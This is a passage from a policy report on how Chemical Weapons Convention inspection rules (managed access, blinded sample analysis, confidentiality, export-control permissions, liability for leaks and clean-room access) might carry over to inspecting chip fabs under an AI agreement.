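In the slowest case, inspectors enter 120 hours after the request, the same notice that a Schedule 3 plant gets before a routine visit. A host could remove a good deal in that time, so within 12 hours of the team's arrival it must start recording every vehicle that leaves, using traffic logs, photographs or video. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they take over this monitoring and can examine departing vehicles under managed access, but they cannot search people leaving the site or their private cars.

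No citizen of the requesting or inspected state can serve on the inspection team. The requesting state may send an observer, but the host may refuse to admit them, and the refusal then goes into the final report. The Bureau of Industry and Security points out that the Convention's confidentiality rules do not bind the observer. A company with valuable secrets might therefore worry more about the observer than about the inspection team, but the host decides how much of the site the observer sees.

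### What the host may hide, and what it owes in return

Inside the perimeter, the host must allow the greatest degree of access it can, taking into account any constitutional protections for property and against searches. It negotiates with the inspectors over each sensitive place. Part X names several measures it may take to protect information that has nothing to do with chemical weapons:

- Removing sensitive papers from offices.
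- Shrouding, which means covering displays, stored goods and equipment, including computers and other electronics, so that inspectors cannot study them.
- Logging off computers and turning off devices that display data. A covered control panel might still show something at the edges, whereas a dark screen shows nothing.
- Limiting the analysis of samples to the presence or absence of listed chemicals and the substances they break down into.
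- Random selective access. The host asks the inspectors to pick a given number or percentage of buildings, and only those are open to them. The same method works for the contents of a sensitive building.
- In exceptional cases, letting only individual inspectors into certain parts of the site.

These are examples, and the two sides can agree on others. Random selective access is the most interesting for a fab because inspectors who check a small sample can have a considerable chance of catching a cheat. Suppose a building has 20 identical storage cabinets and the host has hidden something in four of them. If the inspectors choose five to open, they will find at least one of the four about 72 percent of the time, though the host has shown only a quarter of the contents. The method depends on the host not knowing the choice in advance and not being able to move anything afterward. It works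 badly if the host has hidden something in only one cabinet, because the inspectors would miss it 75 percent of the time.

If the host gives less than full access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the inspectors' concern another way. It must also try to show that anything it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspected violation. Part X suggests lifting part of a shroud or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. If inspectors suspected that a covered machine was a reactor, for example, the host might uncover just enough of it to show that no pipes run into it.

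A host can make every reasonable effort and still fail to convince others that it is complying. The Convention does not treat this as a violation in itself. The final report of a challenge inspection contains an assessment of how much access and cooperation the host granted, and the Executive Council considers whether a violation has occurred. Too much secrecy can also hurt the host in routine inspections. According to UKNA, inspectors may record an "uncertainty" if they could not see enough to rule out Schedule 1 chemicals or could not complete the mass balance. This is very rare, and other member states read it as a sign that the country is not complying.

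UKNA advises companies to use managed access sparingly, because routine use arouses suspicion and leads to more questions. A fab could not follow this advice, because almost every machine in it displays or contains something secret. The host and the inspectors would need to agree in advance on the covers for each machine, so that only an unexpected cover would arouse suspicion.

### An analyser that reports only listed chemicals

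A sample could reveal far more than a glance at a control panel. Inspectors analyse samples with a gas chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph sends the vaporised sample down a long, thin tube, and different compounds take different times to pass through. The mass spectrometer then breaks up the molecules of each compound and records the masses of the fragments. A computer identifies the compound by comparing this pattern, called a spectrum, with a library of known spectra.

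With a large general library, the computer could identify much of what was in the sample, including solvents, intermediate products and impurities. A competitor's chemist could work out a good part of the process from such a list. The instrument therefore also has a blinded mode, termed "restricted" in an OPCW description of its laboratory methods. In this mode, inspectors use only the OPCW's own database instead of the general libraries. They learn the name of any listed chemical the analyser finds, or that it found none.

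Negotiators asked for such a function before the treaty came into force. *A data analysis routine to protect confidential information during GC-MS analysis*, an early and admittedly unfinished attempt to build one, cites an expert group's requirement that the equipment identify and record relevant chemicals while suppressing everything else. Arms control specialists call this kind of arrangement an information barrier, meaning equipment or a procedure that measures something secret and releases only an agreed answer.

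Only the software limits what the inspectors see, because the spectrometer still measures every compound that reaches it. The host has to trust that the computer is not secretly storing data on the compounds it doesn't report, and the inspectors have to trust that nobody has altered it to miss a nerve agent. The Convention addresses both concerns by controlling the equipment. The OPCW keeps, calibrates and approves the instruments and protects them against tampering, and the host can check at the point of entry that they match their approved description. British escorts also check that the team's hard drives are empty before it leaves.

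Blinding also makes the inspection less sensitive, since the analyser ignores any compound outside the database, even a new and deadly one. According to an undated OPCW presentation, the database held validated data on more than 5,000 scheduled chemicals but still needed data on relevant chemicals outside the schedules. To add an entry, evaluators examine the submitted data before a validation group meets, and the group then forwards the approved sets to the OPCW's Director-General (OPCW, 2018). The group's mass spectrometry experts recommended in OPCW (2019) that the strongest peak in a high-resolution spectrum lie within 2.5 parts per million of its theoretical mass, which is 0.0005 units for a fragment with a mass of 200 units.

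The blinded mode has had only modest use in industry because inspectors seldom take samples there. An undated bulletin on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site mentions only a few cases of sampling at Schedule 2 plants and none at plants in the less dangerous classes. UKNA's guide describes occasional sampling at all three classes of plant. The method seems to work technically, but inspectors seem to have much less practice with it than with looking around a plant and reading its records.

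### What happens to the information afterwards

Inspectors still see some confidential information despite all these measures, because they need it. Under the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW may ask only for the minimum its work requires, and inspectors may not record anything they learn by chance that is unrelated to compliance. Information is confidential if the state it concerns designates it so, or if the Director-General judges that a leak could do damage.

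The OPCW gives each item of information a level of sensitivity. According to OPCW (2008), a handbook for national authorities, the level depends partly on the damage that disclosure could do to a state or company and the advantage it could give to someone else. OPCW (2017) records the member states' decision on a revised classification system with three levels: restricted, protected and highly protected. Staff see an item only if their work requires it, and the OPCW stores information, as far as possible, in a form that does not directly identify the plant. Photographs and plans that inspectors need only at one site can stay there in a sealed container until the next visit.

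The host can also request changes to the inspection report. Within 20 days after a challenge inspection, it receives a draft and can identify confidential material unrelated to chemical weapons that it does not want shared outside the OPCW's staff. The OPCW decides which requests to accept. The final report goes to all member states, so in a fab inspection this review would be a last chance for the host to catch details that reveal process secrets.

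Declarations are less protected than the papers inspectors read on site, because the OPCW routinely passes declarations to other member states. If a chip agreement copied this rule, every party would see a fab's declared wafer and chip counts and could work out its yield from them.

The Annex is weakest at protecting information that inspectors remember. Each inspector signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. A separate rule forbids former staff from disclosing confidential information at any time, and the Annex provides for investigations and penalties. But the Annex does not prevent a former inspector from working for a competitor. Five years may also be too short for chip making, since CXMT reportedly took more than five years to reach the 18-nanometre class using Samsung's process plan.

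### The record since 1997

Around 1990, before governments settled the treaty's rules, several of them held trial inspections at chemical plants. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, studied what the treaty would mean for American chemical companies. Trials are a good way to find out which rooms, records and samples reveal secrets, because the company's engineers can review the inspectors' notes afterwards. They are weaker evidence of how managed access works between rivals, because a volunteer host has little to hide and the inspectors have little reason to suspect it.

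Real inspections are better evidence. In its first seventeen years, the OPCW carried out more than 5,000 inspections in 86 countries, at both weapons sites and industrial plants. The UK alone receives about ten a year, and most end without incident or unresolved issues, according to UKNA, which helps run them and has some interest in a favourable account. If companies had regularly noticed serious losses of trade secrets, governments would probably have faced strong pressure to change the system. But a company may not notice a loss, because a competitor who improves a process could have made the discovery independently. Frequent, obvious leaks are therefore unlikely, but the rate of unnoticed ones is unknown.

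No challenge inspection had taken place anywhere by May 2006, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and UKNA's guide states that no member state has yet requested or received one. The guide mentions a ministry that the UK created only in 2023, so this was probably still true in 2023. The UK and some other states have held practice challenge inspections with the OPCW.

States have had occasions to request a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2019 law journal article, argues that the US-led coalition should have requested one instead of bombing Syria in April 2018. The rules may discourage requests. The Executive Council reviews every challenge inspection for abuse and can consider making an abusive requester pay some of the cost. A requester may also fear that the host will remove the evidence before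 inspectors can find it and then present the result as proof of innocence. Some officials and analysts have warned that the procedure will lose its deterrent effect if nobody ever uses it.

The most detailed rules on managed access thus come from a procedure that no state has used in earnest. Plant operators use many of the same measures during routine inspections, which offers some reassurance. But they have usually had an interest in finishing the inspection quickly, and they have not had to hide most of the building.

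### What carries over to a fab

Many of the procedures would work at a fab with few changes. The host's staff could take the photographs and handle the samples, and the host could keep duplicates. Inspectors could look at machines from the outside, with the recipe screens turned off. The Convention requires inspectors to follow a site's rules for protecting "controlled environments", a phrase broad enough to cover a clean room.

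The rules for monitoring exits would need more work for fabs. One person can carry a standard carrier of 25 wafers, enough for about 1,500 large AI dies, so exempting people and private cars from searches would leave a much larger gap at a fab than at a plant that handles chemicals by the tonne. Chemicals also leave traces, which the Convention lets inspectors look for by taking wipes from surfaces and samples of air, soil and waste water. A wafer leaves no residue once it has been removed, so inspectors would have to look for it in the records.

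Inspectors would also return to the same few fabs much more often than they do to chemical plants. British Schedule 2 sites receive a visit every three or four years on average, but if an AI agreement depended on quarterly chip counts, inspectors might visit a leading fab several times a year. Even if each visit were harmless on its own, inspectors could compare visits to learn how quickly the company was expanding or replacing its machines.

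A more basic difficulty is that the Convention's protective measures apply to information *unrelated* to chemical weapons. A chemical plant can cover an unrelated machine without weakening the inspection. A fab could not withhold its wafer starts and test results on the same grounds, because they are part of what the inspection has to check, and managed access offers no way to check these numbers without showing them to someone. The blinded analyser comes closest, because it examines the sensitive material and releases only the answer.

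A blinded instrument would be hard to build for a governance feature. Chemical inspectors mostly confirm that something forbidden is absent, while fab inspectors would have to confirm that something required is present in every AI chip. If the instrument misses its target at a chemical plant, a violation goes undetected, but the same error at a fab makes a compliant host look guilty, and the host may then have to reveal more of the chip to prove that the feature is there.

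The analyser also relies on a signature that everybody can agree on. Sarin has the same spectrum wherever someone makes it, so a chemist who has never seen the plant can add that spectrum to a database. By contrast, two companies could meet a requirement for a protected identity key with different circuits in different parts of the die. A circuit could also match the agreed layout but be disconnected, so the test would have to check its function as well as its layout. Before inspectors could use a blinded test, negotiators would need to define the feature, choose the measurement and accept a reference for each chip design, then repeat the process when the design changed. The reference itself might contain some of the designer's secrets, unlike the molecular spectra in the OPCW's database.

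## Legal permission to show controlled technology, and remedies for leaks

Showing inspectors a fab's technology could break the law even if the host and the inspection team had agreed on exactly what to show. Several governments regulate who may learn about leading-edge chip technology as well as who may buy it. Chemical weapons inspectors needed legal permission to look around American plants, and fab inspectors would probably need permission from several governments at once.

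### When looking counts as exporting

An unusually explicit US rule treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as a "deemed export". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, counts a foreign person's "visual or other inspection" of an item as a release if it reveals controlled technology, and treats conversations and written exchanges the same way. The rule treats the technology as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

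A similar rule applies abroad. A Taiwanese fab that showed US-controlled technology to a South Korean inspector would be making a "deemed reexport" to South Korea, but showing it to a Taiwanese inspector would not count as one.

An export-control briefing hosted by ESD Alliance (2026), a trade group for the chip design industry, lists facility tours among the ways to make a deemed export. But a tour is an export only if it reveals technology, which the briefing defines as information necessary to develop, produce, use or maintain an item. An inspector who walks past closed machines with dark screens learns very little such information, so shrouding would protect the host from prosecution as well as from competitors.

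US law identifies controlled technology by codes on the Commerce Control List. These are the most relevant to a fab:

| Entry | Technology it covers | How an inspector might learn it |
|---|---|---|
| 3E905 | Making gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side | From a recipe screen or the process flow |
| 3E001 | Developing or producing AI chips above set performance limits, among other items | From design documents |
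| 3E993 and 3E994 | Developing or producing certain chipmaking machines | From a toolmaker's drawings or an open chamber |

According to *Classification Details*, an unofficial copy of the list, entry 3E905 covers process technology at a wafer fab but not the file that holds a chip's physical layout. An AI chip's layout may still fall under 3E001. The entries for machines depend on hardware details. eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, describes one controlled type of etching machine by its pulsed power, gas valves that switch in under half a second, and a wafer holder with at least ten separately heated or cooled zones. An inspector who recorded these features would learn why the machine is controlled, but not necessarily how to build one.

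The list also changes quickly. A rule published in the Federal Register (2024) on 5 December changed several machine and technology entries and gave companies until 31 December to comply. A facility agreement that copied the codes could be out of date before the first inspection.

### Ten seconds at a recipe screen

Suppose a fab in the United States makes chips with gate-all-around transistors. One of the inspectors is an Indian citizen who later became a permanent resident of Canada. She passes an etching machine whose operator forgot to turn off the screen. For ten seconds she reads the gas flows, pressure and power levels for a step that shapes the transistor channels, but she writes nothing down.

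The fab has probably just exported 3E905 technology to Canada, even though the inspector meant well and took no notes. The fab has broken the law if the export needed a licence and no exception applied. The risk would be much greater if the inspector were a Chinese citizen, because US policy since 2022 has aimed to keep this technology out of China. If the inspector had turned on the screen herself, she might be liable too, since BIS requires authorisation for an act that releases technology "to yourself or another person".

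If the screen had shown only a carrier number and the words "step running", the fab would have a good argument that it released nothing. Paper documents need the same care as screens. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guide from a US national laboratory, lists reading specifications and plans as examples of visual inspection.

Fabs already employ foreign engineers who see recipes, but the permission for those engineers would not cover an inspector, who is neither an employee nor a contractor. *Deemed Export License Requirements and Reporting* (2024), a chart by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, shows that a general order lets companies share 3E905 technology with certain foreign employees and contractors they had hired by 6 September 2024, if the companies report it.

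### Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and China

Taiwan's National Security Act, as amended in 2022, sets a prison term of five to twelve years for stealing national core key technologies for a foreign country or disclosing them without the owner's authorisation. The government's first list of these technologies, from December 2023, includes chip production at 14 nanometres and below. Even with the owner's authorisation, the fab may need an export permit under Taiwan's separate controls on strategic goods and technology.

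South Korea requires companies to get government approval before transferring a national core technology abroad if the state helped pay for its development, and to notify the government beforehand if it did not. Amendments in force since July 2025 raised the maximum fine for leaking such a technology abroad to 6.5 billion won. Under the same amendments, prosecutors need to prove only that the leaker knew the technology would be used abroad, whereas before they had to prove that this was the leaker's purpose. In 2019, after the dispute over Samsung's exposure reports, the legislature barred public bodies from disclosing information about national core technologies except in narrow circumstances. A Korean official escorting foreign inspectors would have to consider that rule.

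The Netherlands has no leading-edge fab, but ASML builds its lithography machines there. The country applies the European Union's controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, and since September 2023 has had its own licensing rules for advanced chipmaking equipment. European law has no general equivalent of the deemed export. Its export controls mainly cover technology that leaves the Union, including by e-mail, and restrict technical help to foreign visitors only for certain military and weapons-related uses. An inspector could probably look at a machine in a Dutch factory without causing an export, but might need a licence to take home technical notes. Since May 2025, Dutch criminal law has covered more kinds of spying for foreign governments, including some that involve no state secrets.

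China's Export Control Law of 2020 resembles the American rule in that it covers Chinese organisations and citizens who provide controlled items, including technology, to foreigners. It also forbids people in China to send information about export controls abroad if it could endanger national security. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, lets officials classify scientific and economic information. Since its revision in 2023, the Counter-Espionage Law has covered documents and data "related to national security and interests" even when they are not state secrets, and it does not clearly define that phrase. An American fab can at least look up a code, but a Chinese fab manager would find it harder to know in advance whether an equipment list was safe to show, and would probably want written instructions from the government before admitting inspectors.

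### One machine under four sets of rules

SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi, China. Its Chinese plants and Samsung's rely heavily on etching machines from US suppliers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, according to Khaleej Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (2026). If an AI agreement covered memory chips, a Brazilian inspector might want to study the screen and the inside of one of those machines.

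| Source of the restriction | Why it could apply | Who could give permission |
|---|---|---|
| US export rules | The machine and the toolmaker's original settings come from the United States | BIS |
| South Korean technology law | A Korean company developed the DRAM process | The South Korean government |
| Chinese secrecy and export-control law | The plant is in China, and officials may consider its equipment or output sensitive | The Chinese government |
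| Confidentiality contract | The toolmaker owns the software, the manuals and the chamber design | The toolmaker |

If the inspector moved on to a lithography machine from ASML, the conditions of the machine's Dutch export licence might also apply. None of these permissions replaces another. Under BIS's rules, complying with US requirements does not excuse anyone from complying with foreign ones, or vice versa.

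A single screen could also mix information that US rules cover with information they don't. The rules cover American technology anywhere in the world, but foreign technology only in certain cases, such as when it contains more than a set share of controlled American content (25 percent for most countries). Settings that Korean engineers worked out themselves might not be covered, even if the toolmaker's original settings on the next line are.

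Even if every government agreed to an inspection, the host could still breach its confidentiality contract with the toolmaker. These contracts often allow disclosures that the law requires, but if the host merely consents to an inspection, the toolmaker could argue that the disclosure was voluntary. An inspection agreement would be safer if it obliged governments to require the disclosure by law.

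### How US law admits chemical weapons inspectors

The United States has already solved part of this problem for inspectors from the OPCW. eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (June 2026 version) sets out a standing exception to the licensing rules. It authorises the release of controlled technology about an inspection site to foreign members of the team, both through their "visual inspection of U.S.-origin equipment or facilities" and through what the host tells them. The exception applies only if business information stays strictly confidential.

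The same regulation has a narrower exception for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. This exception covers goods and software that the agency needs for its work but does not mention technology that inspectors see. The chemical exception is therefore the better model for a fab, though it excludes samples that inspectors collect in the United States. If a chip agreement copied this wording, inspectors could look at a wafer in the fab but would need separate permission to take a die to a laboratory abroad.

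Export permission alone does not authorise the government to hand over a company's secrets. The 1998 law that carries out the Convention, part of the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, requires the government to give confidential business information to the OPCW and other member states where the Convention calls for it. The law also exempts this information from ordinary public requests. If the government decides that publication is in the national interest, it must normally give the company 30 days' notice and hear its objections. Officials who knowingly leak protected information face up to five years in prison, and this section also applies to OPCW staff.

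Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a facility must point out confidential information during an inspection so that its government escorts can mark and handle it properly. This information includes plant design, operating methods, and records of people and vehicles entering the site. According to CustomsMobile's *Disclosure of confidential business information*, the government labels inspection information "protected" or "highly protected" when giving it to the OPCW.

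The U.S. Code also lets owners take part in preparations for negotiating the facility agreement and observe the negotiations as far as practicable. The agreement cannot take away the owner's right to refuse consent to an inspection. Under the 2010 regulations, if a company did not consent to a challenge inspection within four hours of receiving notice, BIS would help the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant. A fab could therefore make the government go to a judge, but refusing consent would not by itself keep inspectors out.

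### Clauses for a chip agreement

A chip agreement would need at least three legal clauses. The drafts below are illustrations and do not come from any treaty or published proposal. The first would authorise disclosure:

> Each party shall require its facilities to show designated inspectors the information listed in the facility agreement, including by visual inspection, conversation, records and samples. This disclosure is lawful under each party's export-control, secrecy and technology-protection laws, and no private contract may prevent it. If a facility reports an accidental disclosure within 24 hours, neither the facility nor the inspector commits an offence.

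The last sentence is for cases like the forgotten recipe screen. Without it, the fab would have a reason to conceal the mistake, and the inspector a reason not to mention what she saw. The clause would need domestic legislation in most countries, and it would have to bind the machines' countries of origin as well as the host. Until Congress acted, the United States might use an existing exception for projects that support an arrangement with a foreign government or international organisation. It requires written authorisation from the head of a US agency and a contract between the agency and the exporter, so it would suit a pilot inspection better than a permanent system.

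The second clause would deal with who the inspectors are:

> The inspectorate shall give each party a list of proposed inspectors, with their citizenships, permanent residencies and employers over the past ten years. A party may refuse any person within 30 days, but must accept at least two-thirds of the list. It may not refuse an accepted inspector after receiving notice of an inspection.

The time limits follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives states 30 days to reject names on the list of inspectors and does not let them remove an accepted inspector from a team after being notified of an inspection. The employment history responds to the Tokyo Electron case, in which a supplier wanted to know how its customer used its machines. The two-thirds rule protects the inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors, and the agency complained that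 this removed about a third of its most experienced team there. The host of a fab with an unlimited right of refusal could likewise reject every inspector who knew enough about chips to notice a missing wafer.

The third clause would limit the use of the findings:

> Parties may use inspection findings only to judge compliance with this agreement. They may not use them for sanctions, export-control enforcement, trade measures or the prosecution of a facility's suppliers.

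National laws on the Chemical Weapons Convention differ on whether governments may use confidential business information for other purposes. The US law requires the government to share it with other federal agencies to enforce "any other law". British law allows disclosure to enforce restrictions on imports and exports, while German law lets authorities use the data only for the purpose for which they received it, according to Tanzman and Kellman (2000), in *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration*. A host under sanctions would surely insist on something like the German rule.

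Even that rule would be hard to enforce. Suppose an American inspector saw a machine that had reached a Chinese fab despite an export ban. US investigators could quietly look for the same information in shipping records and claim that they had found it independently. The agreement could require a government to prove that its evidence came from an independent source before it imposed sanctions, but the host would have to trust the proof. Keeping the machine's serial number from inspectors would be safer.

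### US checks in Chinese fabs

US officials already have some access to plants in China for export-control purposes. The law allows BIS to check the recipient of controlled goods before granting a licence and to verify the goods after shipment. Its officials must act "with due care" abroad and follow the host country's law as far as possible. In China, they arrange these visits through the Ministry of Commerce. Under a policy from October 2022, if the host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can place the company on a list of recipients it could not verify. After another 60 days, it can begin moving the company to the Entity List, which imposes much stricter limits on buying American goods.

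These checks are the nearest thing to a working precedent for American inspectors in a Chinese fab, but their task is easier. An official verifies that a known machine is where the buyer said it would be and is used for the declared purpose. The exporter has already told the US government what the machine is, so the visit can reveal relatively little about it. Finding undeclared AI chips would require access to wafers and production records unrelated to that machine. The visits also serve export enforcement, a use the third draft clause would forbid. If the same officials did both jobs, a Chinese host would have good reason to doubt that the clause would be followed.

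In 2023 the United States gave Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China a more permanent arrangement by designating them "validated end users", which let them import certain controlled equipment without a licence for each purchase. Companies with this status must keep records and accept on-site reviews by US officials. The United States withdrew the authorisation in 2025 and later granted annual licences covering equipment for 2026. When BIS announced the withdrawal, it said it intended to license what the existing plants needed to operate, but not expansion or technology upgrades.

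According to Khaleej Times, people familiar with the matter said Samsung and SK Hynix still worry that the United States might restrict the servicing and repair of machines they already have. They said the two companies had been testing etching machines from the Chinese company AMEC as a precaution. Samsung denied testing them for its Chinese plant, and SK Hynix declined to comment. If the account is right, uncertainty about American permission is encouraging the companies to look for machines that don't need it.

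An AI agreement could make inspectors' access a condition of buying equipment. A host would accept inspections more readily if they secured its supply of machines and spare parts. But if the other government could cancel that supply each year, the host would have good reason to buy elsewhere, and would then lose its incentive to accept inspections. A treaty right to inspect would be more durable if it did not depend on the plant's import licences.

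### Who pays when a secret leaks

If an OPCW inspector leaks a company's secret, the Convention provides mainly for discipline. The Director-General must investigate if there are sufficient signs of a breach or if a member state alleges one. The Director-General can punish staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. A special commission considers breaches that involve both a member state and the OPCW.

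Inspectors have many of the protections of diplomats, so the host cannot arrest them or search their papers just because it suspects a leak. This prevents the host from using a false accusation to stop an inspection, but it can also shield a guilty inspector. Tanzman and Kellman note that a country could fine OPCW staff for leaks only if the organisation waived their immunity. A company would therefore need the inspector's own employer to let the case proceed.

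The company can't recover its loss from the OPCW either, because the Convention exempts the organisation from liability for breaches by its staff. Under the U.S. Code, however, a company can sue the US government if an inspector takes or discloses its secrets without authorisation, and the government cannot claim its usual immunity. Before going to the Court of Federal Claims over a taking of its property, the company must give a year's notice, and the government spends that year seeking a remedy through diplomacy and other means. If the company establishes an initial case, the government has to disprove it.

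The United States then tries to recover the money abroad through sanctions. A foreign inspector whose actions made the United States liable faces at least ten years of sanctions, including a block on property within US jurisdiction. The same applies to a foreign company that knowingly encouraged the leak. A country that did so faces at least five years of sanctions, though the President can waive these for national security reasons. The government can suspend sanctions on anyone who pays full compensation. It must also deny visas to people involved in certain leaks and to their spouses and minor children.

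Proving the leak would still be hard. The court must consider, among other things, whether similar technology emerged elsewhere "a reasonable time after the inspection". At a fab, that could be several years, and by then a competitor might have found the same solution through its own trials or hired someone who knew it. TSMC had an e-mail and a competitor's chip to support its case against SMIC, but a fab that suspected an inspector might have only a list of visitors and a rival's improved yield.

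Even a successful claim would not undo the leak. The fab would have to show what its lead would have been worth without the leak, so the award would probably rest on a rough estimate. Tanzman and Kellman found that the main international treaties on intellectual property had no specific procedure for such disputes. A chip agreement could create a compensation fund and an expert panel that could award money on a balance of probabilities, without having to identify the guilty inspector. This would make participation less risky for companies, but it might also attract claims from companies that had fallen behind for other reasons.

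### Accusations of spying in Iraq and Iran

A host that suspects inspectors of leaking secrets to a foreign government can end the inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it many of its experts and much of its intelligence equipment. Iraq repeatedly accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States, and in November 1997 expelled its American inspectors. They later returned, but the dispute over access continued. UNSCOM withdrew its staff in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let it return.

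In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to listen to Iraqi military and security communications. Iraq saw this as proof that the inspectors had helped the United States choose targets. US officials acknowledged giving intelligence support but said its purpose was to find weapons Iraq was hiding. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, denied that it had spied for any country. Scott Ritter, a former American inspector, said the United States had taken control of the listening operation and kept much of the material for itself.

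The difficulty arose partly because the same information could serve both purposes. UNSCOM believed that the units guarding Saddam Hussein also helped to hide weapons, so their communications could reveal a weapons store or the president's location. Similarly, a fab's production records can expose undeclared chips or help a foreign government plan sanctions. When the UN replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, it made the new inspectors UN employees instead of borrowing them from governments. This reduced divided loyalties, though it could not stop a government from secretly recruiting an inspector.

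Iran made its accusations against the IAEA in June 2025, around the time of Israeli and American attacks on Iranian nuclear sites. Iranian officials said documents they had obtained from Israel showed the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, cooperating with the Israeli government. They also accused the agency of passing on confidential information, and said its critical report on Iran had helped justify the attacks. Grossi rejected the charge of bias. He said the agency had reported what it found, that it had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb, and that its report could not be a basis for military action. Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency in early July, and the IAEA withdrew its remaining inspectors two days later.

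No independent body accepted by both sides ever ruled on the accusation, so Iran could act on it while the IAEA continued to deny it. A chip agreement could provide for such a body in advance. The agreement could also let the host have an accused inspector replaced at once, but require the host to admit the rest of the team during the investigation. A government that believed inspectors were helping to select bombing targets would probably ignore that rule, but it might work in a dispute over a stolen recipe.

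## Letting inspectors into a clean room, or keeping them out of it

A fab's production floor is a clean room, where the company filters the air and keeps out anything that might shed dust. Even if an inspector has every legal permission, the host could still refuse entry by citing contamination rather than secrecy. This objection is weaker than it used to be, because modern fabs keep wafers almost entirely apart from people. But the equipment that separates them also makes visiting the floor less useful to an inspector.

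### What people can do to wafers

A particle a tenth of a micrometre across is several times wider than the thinnest wires on a leading chip, and can break a wire or join two together. The international standard ISO 14644-1 sorts clean rooms into nine classes by the number of particles per cubic metre of air, and each class allows ten times as many as the one before. The table gives the limits for five of the classes. The last column is a rough guide and not part of the standard.

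| Class | 0.1 micrometres or larger | 0.3 micrometres or larger | 0.5 micrometres or larger | Where to expect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 1 | 10 | – | – | The cleanest enclosed spaces |
| ISO 3 | 1,000 | 102 | 35 | Inside the loading section of a modern machine |
| ISO 5 | 100,000 | 10,200 | 3,520 | Older fabs, where wafers travel in the open |
| ISO 6 | 1,000,000 | 102,000 | 35,200 | Floors where wafers stay in sealed carriers |
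| ISO 9 | – | – | 35,200,000 | Ordinary room air |

People constantly shed skin flakes, hair and fibres. The most widely quoted figures date from the 1960s and come from Philip Austin, an American clean-room specialist. By these figures, a person standing still in a simple smock sheds about 100,000 particles of 0.3 micrometres or larger per minute, and a person moving vigorously sheds about a million. A full coverall reduces both figures roughly tenfold, and the best fabrics reduce them much further. Fabs rarely publish how visitors affect their yield.

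A rough calculation shows why clothing matters. Suppose clean air flows down from the ceiling at 0.45 metres per second, a common design speed, so that each square metre of ceiling supplies 27 cubic metres of air per minute. If a visitor moving vigorously in a coverall releases 100,000 particles a minute into the air from one square metre of ceiling, that air will then contain about 3,700 particles per cubic metre. That is within the ISO 5 limit but 36 times the ISO 3 limit, so a visitor could be harmless on the open floor but a serious problem next to an exposed wafer.

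Besides particles, people can bring in sodium from sweat and metals from cosmetics, which can get into a transistor's insulating layer and change the voltage at which it switches. A few parts per billion of ammonia, which people give off in breath and sweat, can spoil the pattern in some light-sensitive films. Vibration blurs the image in a lithography machine or an electron microscope. Lithography areas have yellow lighting because the films react to blue and ultraviolet light, both of which a camera flash contains.

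Visitors therefore have to remove make-up and jewellery, leave phones and ordinary paper outside (paper sheds fibres), and put on a hair cover, mask, hood, coverall, boots and gloves. They usually dress from the head down, so that whatever falls off lands on clothes they have yet to cover. Some fabs also send people through an air shower. A newcomer might need a quarter of an hour and some practice. The procedure also helps protect secrets, because it gives the host a good reason to take away phones and supply special notebooks that stay on site.

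In a modern 300-millimetre fab, wafers travel in sealed plastic carriers, which small vehicles on ceiling tracks lower onto each machine's loading port. The machine opens the carrier against a sealed door, and a robot moves the wafers into air much cleaner than the air on the floor. A visitor in the aisle therefore hardly ever shares air with a wafer. The main exceptions are machines opened for repair, some laboratories, and older plants where people still carry open cassettes. Toolmakers' engineers work on the same floors every day, so a host could hardly argue that two more trained people would ruin production.

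Toxic and flammable gases are a better reason to restrict where inspectors walk. Fabs use arsine and phosphine to add arsenic and phosphorus to silicon, and the US workplace limit for arsine is only 0.05 parts per million. Silane, which supplies silicon for new layers, can catch fire on contact with air. Chlorine and hydrogen fluoride are also common. Fabs contain the gases in double-walled pipes and ventilated cabinets, with detectors that shut off the supply and set off an evacuation alarm. Inspectors would need safety training and an escort, especially on the level below the clean room, which houses the pumps and waste-gas equipment. That level also has rooms and shafts where someone could store or move carriers, so a host should not be able to bar inspectors from it entirely.

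### What a small increase in defects would cost

The yield formula shows why fabs are so careful anyway. In the earlier example, a wafer with 60 sites for dies of 8 square centimetres and 0.10 defects per square centimetre gave about 27 working dies. If the defect density rises to 0.11, it gives about 25. About five extra defects per wafer, accumulated over hundreds of steps, therefore reduce the fab's output by nearly 8 percent, or roughly 2,000 large AI chips per 1,000 wafers.

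This example illustrates how sensitive the yield is, but it does not measure the damage a visitor causes. Someone who never comes near an open wafer may well cause none. It would also be difficult to prove that a visit had caused a loss. The number of good dies on a single wafer varies by about four in either direction by chance, so a loss of two would not stand out. A loss of two per wafer across a full carrier of 25 probably would, but a worn part or an impure batch of chemicals could also have caused it. A host that claimed compensation would need to show that the loss affected only the wafers open to the air near the inspectors.

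### The cascade halls of uranium plants

Uranium enrichment plants are the closest precedent for admitting inspectors to a secret production hall. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Most power reactors need up to 5 percent, and weapons usually need around 90 percent. A centrifuge spins a uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators pipe many together into a cascade, and a large plant has many cascades in cascade halls. A plant built for reactor fuel can make weapons material if its operator reconnects the pipes so that one cascade feeds the next.

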